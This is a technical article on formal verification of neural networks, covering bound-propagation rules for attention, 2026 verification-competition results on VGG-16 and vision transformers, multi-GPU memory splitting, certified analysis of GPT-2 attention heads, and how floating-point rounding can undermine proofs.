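Bound propagation does not require rewriting the whole network for a solver, but it still depends on the architecture. Each operation needs its own rule for computing valid bounds on its outputs from bounds on its inputs, and someone has to prove that the rule is correct.

A new bounding rule can take a lot of work to derive, as it does for transformers. Their attention layers multiply computed values by each other, whereas a ReLU network only multiplies values by fixed weights. If q and k both lie between 0 and 1, then q and k are each an upper bound on their product. When q = 0.2 and k = 0.9, the product is 0.18, so q is a close bound and k is a loose one. If the two values are swapped, k is the closer bound.

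An earlier rule always used the same one of these limits. The smaller of the two would be tighter, but it isn't a straight line, and carrying both alternatives through every product would make the number of bounds grow exponentially. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, express the smaller one with a ReLU, as q − ReLU(q − k). They can then apply the known ReLU lines, which give:

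qk ≤ (1 − α)q + αk

This is valid for any α between 0 and 1, so gradient steps can again find the best slope. Liu and colleagues tested the idea on 1,400 problems with ten small transformer models. It gave tighter results than the earlier rule on most of them, but took longer.

Developers can use existing rules for common layers. The library behind α,β-CROWN covers convolutions, pooling, transformers and trigonometric functions. Other tools cover less, such as Bright, which accepts only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLUs. Albarghouthi adds that each way of representing sets of values, and each kind of property, may need custom operations. A gradient search can handle a new layer as soon as somebody can train it, but bound propagation first needs a rule for that layer. A mistake in the rule can produce a false proof, as the pooling-layer bug exposed by SoundnessBench did.

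### VGG-16 and the vision transformers in 2026

The 2026 competition tested these methods on VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, and on two image transformers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. The table shows how many properties each tool proved. No tool found a counterexample for any of these networks.

| Tool | VGG-16, of 18 | Vision transformers, of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 18 | 123 |
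| Vibecheck | 16 | 111 |
| PyRAT | 15 | 70 |
| NeuralSAT | 15 | 63 |
| n2v | – | 20 |
| ACT | – | 200 |

The VGG-16 problems ranged from changes to a single pixel to changes in all 150,528 input values. The organisers allowed six hours for the whole set, an average of 20 minutes per problem, and all four successful tools ran on a machine with one 24 GB GPU. α,β-CROWN therefore proved every property in the set, for a network this large, on fairly modest hardware. A gradient search could not have settled any of these problems, because it can only find counterexamples and none existed.

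At most two of the 18 proofs depend on α,β-CROWN alone. The agreement between tools is meaningful because PyRAT's method uses zonotopes, while α,β-CROWN's uses lines. Vibecheck is also a separate program, which its developers built in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from it.

The result does not show that VGG-16 is robust in general, because the benchmark's description states how many values could change but not by how much, and robustness to small changes is much easier to prove. The 18 proofs also cannot be compared directly with α,β-CROWN's 14 in 2022. That year, five tools produced a counterexample to one of the VGG-16 problems, which would be impossible if the problems and rules had stayed the same and all 18 proofs are correct. The problems may have changed, since a random seed selects the pixels. The earlier rules also accepted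 counterexamples that slightly missed the stated limits.

Simple bound propagation was not enough at this size. SuperSimple, which uses α-CROWN without branch and bound and ran without a GPU, was entered in every benchmark but has no listed result for VGG-16. The tool nnenum also has no listed result for VGG-16, although it had proved 11 of the properties in 2022.

α,β-CROWN proved only 62% of the properties for the vision transformers, although VGG-16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters. Attention is one likely reason, but the selection of problems also matters. The α,β-CROWN team had removed every image that plain linear bounds could easily prove, as well as those where PGD found a counterexample, so only the harder cases remained. The tools also had just 100 seconds for each one. The changes were small, at most 1/255 per value.

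Other results from the competition also show that parameter count alone doesn't set the difficulty:

- Four verifiers settled all 32 problems in a set whose networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs.
- No tool proved a single property of the binarised traffic-sign networks, which have fewer than 2 million parameters.
- In tests for another set, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 6.6% of images for one small classifier, but on only 1.3% for a classifier with the same architecture that had been trained to withstand larger changes.

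The number of undecided ReLUs, which depends on the weights and on the size of the allowed set, affects how hard a network is to verify, independently of what the network computes. The clearest evidence comes from Relusplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function but more of its ReLUs can be either on or off. The rewritten networks are harder to verify. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120 Relusplitter problems, while NeuralSAT settled 108 and PyRAT 94. VGG-16 may be manageable because most of its ReLUs probably stay as they were when only a few pixels change slightly.

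### How to check ACT's perfect score

ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer properties, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The organisers counted them all as correct because nobody had produced a counterexample. But the benchmark had been filtered to exclude images with known counterexamples, so a program that always answered "no counterexample" would have got the same score. The team that proposed the benchmark warns that the benchmark may not reveal unsound tools.

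Some evidence casts doubt on the result. On the CIFAR-100 classifiers, ACT proved 35 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 127, so ACT isn't generally the stronger verifier. ACT also gave ten wrong answers in the regular track, and Marabou's perfect score on vision transformers in 2023 turned out to be unsound. None of this shows that ACT's proofs are wrong, since many of the properties may well hold.

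A quick test of ACT's soundness would be to run it on the images that the benchmark's designers removed because PGD had found counterexamples. A sound verifier can't prove the property for any of those images. A harder test would be to plant hidden counterexamples in a vision transformer, and Zhou and colleagues have already included such models in their work on SoundnessBench.

A tester can also compare ACT's limits with ordinary runs of the network. If any allowed input gives a value outside the limits, even in an inner layer, the limits are wrong. ACT already includes such a check, but it can find only errors that show up on the sampled inputs.

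The most convincing check would be a proof whose steps a separate, simpler program could verify. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

### Splitting the bounds across GPUs

Memory limits the scale of bound propagation because it must store the weights, the matrices that link each layer's bounds to the inputs, and the slopes. In June 2026, Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two techniques used to train large models to split this data across two GPUs.

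With tensor parallelism, each GPU holds half of every weight matrix and half of every bounding matrix. This cut peak memory per GPU from 26.8 GB to 13.5 GB on a network with just over a billion weights. But the network had only one hidden layer, and the experiment did not test whether the bounds could prove anything.

For deeper networks, this version uses plain intervals inside the divided layers, which loosens the bounds. On small digit classifiers from the competition, the lower bound differed from the single-GPU result by 5.6 with four layers and by 792 with six. Bounds that loose are still valid, but they are useless for proving most properties.

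The other technique, fully sharded data parallelism, divides only the stored weights among the GPUs. The GPUs assemble each layer's weights when they need them and discard them after use. The arithmetic doesn't change, so the bounds are bit-for-bit identical to those from a single GPU. On wide networks, peak memory fell by 34% to 39%. Vorobyov and Ilyushin also used this method to complete a branch-and-bound proof for a CIFAR-100 classifier, though that network has fewer than 4 million parameters.

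During branch and bound, the slopes took up more memory than the weights, and neither technique was designed to divide them. The slopes take up so much memory because the program stores them for individual neurons while working on many cases at once. If VGG-16's 13.6 million neurons each needed one four-byte slope per case, a thousand cases would take 54 GB, about a hundred times as much as the weights. Dividing the weights of a larger network among more GPUs therefore won't be enough. Vorobyov and Ilyushin consider the slopes the main problem for future work.

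### GPT-2 and larger language models

Two studies from autumn 2026 applied related methods to language models with more than 100 million parameters, but neither proves that a whole model's answers are safe.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied the attention heads of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*. An attention head gives each token weights that determine how much information that token takes from the other tokens. One property they studied was that a head's highest weight stays on the same token when each number in the input embeddings changes by at most ε.

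They tested first-layer heads that earlier research had identified as detectors of repeated tokens, using 60 prompts that each contain a repeated name. For one head, they certified the property on all 60 prompts at ε = 0.0005 and on 95% at ε = 0.001. For another, they certified it on only one prompt at ε = 0.0005. They could not certify it for either head at ε = 0.002. Earlier research had given the two heads the same role, so the certificates revealed a difference that looking at individual inputs had missed.

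These changes are too small to turn one token into another. The study estimates that an ε of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token. The original prompt is therefore the only actual text in the certified region.

The guarantee also becomes weaker deeper in the model. For the first layer, the limits on the highest attention weight follow entirely from formulas. For results that span several layers, Zhang and colleagues approximate the earlier layers with a linear function, estimate the error from samples, and multiply that estimate by a safety factor. They call these results sound because a looser formula with a guaranteed limit exists, but the reported figures use the sampled estimate, which, like CLEVER, can miss the worst case. Random sampling and PGD found no violation of a certificate in 450 tests, which supports the certificates but doesn't prove them.

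On GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, the method certified the property in 41.1% of cases and took about 45 minutes per input. Sampling and PGD found no counterexample in 90.9% of cases, so if the certificates are correct, the property holds in between 41.1% and 90.9% of cases.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, allowed much larger changes, replacing words with synonyms. They examined simpler networks that researchers train to imitate parts of a model in order to interpret it, and did not verify the language model's answers. A gradient attack gave a lower bound on the largest difference between the imitation and the original, and a verifier gave an upper bound.

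They did this separately for every layer of GPT-2, and also studied models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Both the upper limits and the lower limits from the attacks rose in GPT-2's later layers, so loose bounds alone can't explain the increase. When they retrained one imitation network in GPT-2's sixth layer with verification in mind, the proven limit on its error fell by about 90%.

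Ladner and Althoff state that verifiers do not yet scale to the full model. For each layer, they built the set of allowed values around the values that altered sentences produced at that layer, instead of propagating one set through all the earlier layers. The proofs are valid for those sets, but nobody has proved that the sets contain everything the earlier layers could produce.

Tighter bounds may not help much with changes this large. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed the model's next-token prediction in 21% of cases. The robustness property is false in those cases, so even tighter bounds cannot prove it, and searching for counterexamples is more useful.

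The NeuralSAT team has also proposed ZonoGPT, which Ladner and colleagues cite as a step towards a zonotope-like representation for verifying large GPT models.

### Proofs and rounded arithmetic

A proof in exact arithmetic can fail for a deployed network that rounds its numbers, an objection that Szász and colleagues raised in 2025.

Suppose a network adds 100,000,000 to 1, then subtracts 100,000,000. The exact result is 1. In single precision, neighbouring numbers of this size are 8 apart, so a program that follows this order rounds the sum to 100,000,000 and gets 0. A program that instead combines the two large numbers before adding the 1 gets 1. Both programs run the same network, but a proof that the output is always 1 holds for only one of them. Someone could deliberately build such a difference into a network.

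Ordinary networks rarely contain numbers that differ so much in size, so rounding matters mainly when a bound satisfies the property by a tiny margin. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues fixed which software versions are used to check counterexamples. This makes borderline verdicts repeatable, but they acknowledge that another implementation might give a different verdict. Proofs did not have to pass a comparable check against the running network.

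A verifier can include rounding errors in its bounds. PyRAT's developers say it does this on CPUs, but they rely on GPUs for large networks. Anyone who depends on a proof for a network like VGG-16 should therefore ask which arithmetic the proof covers and whether the deployed program performs the same operations in the same order.
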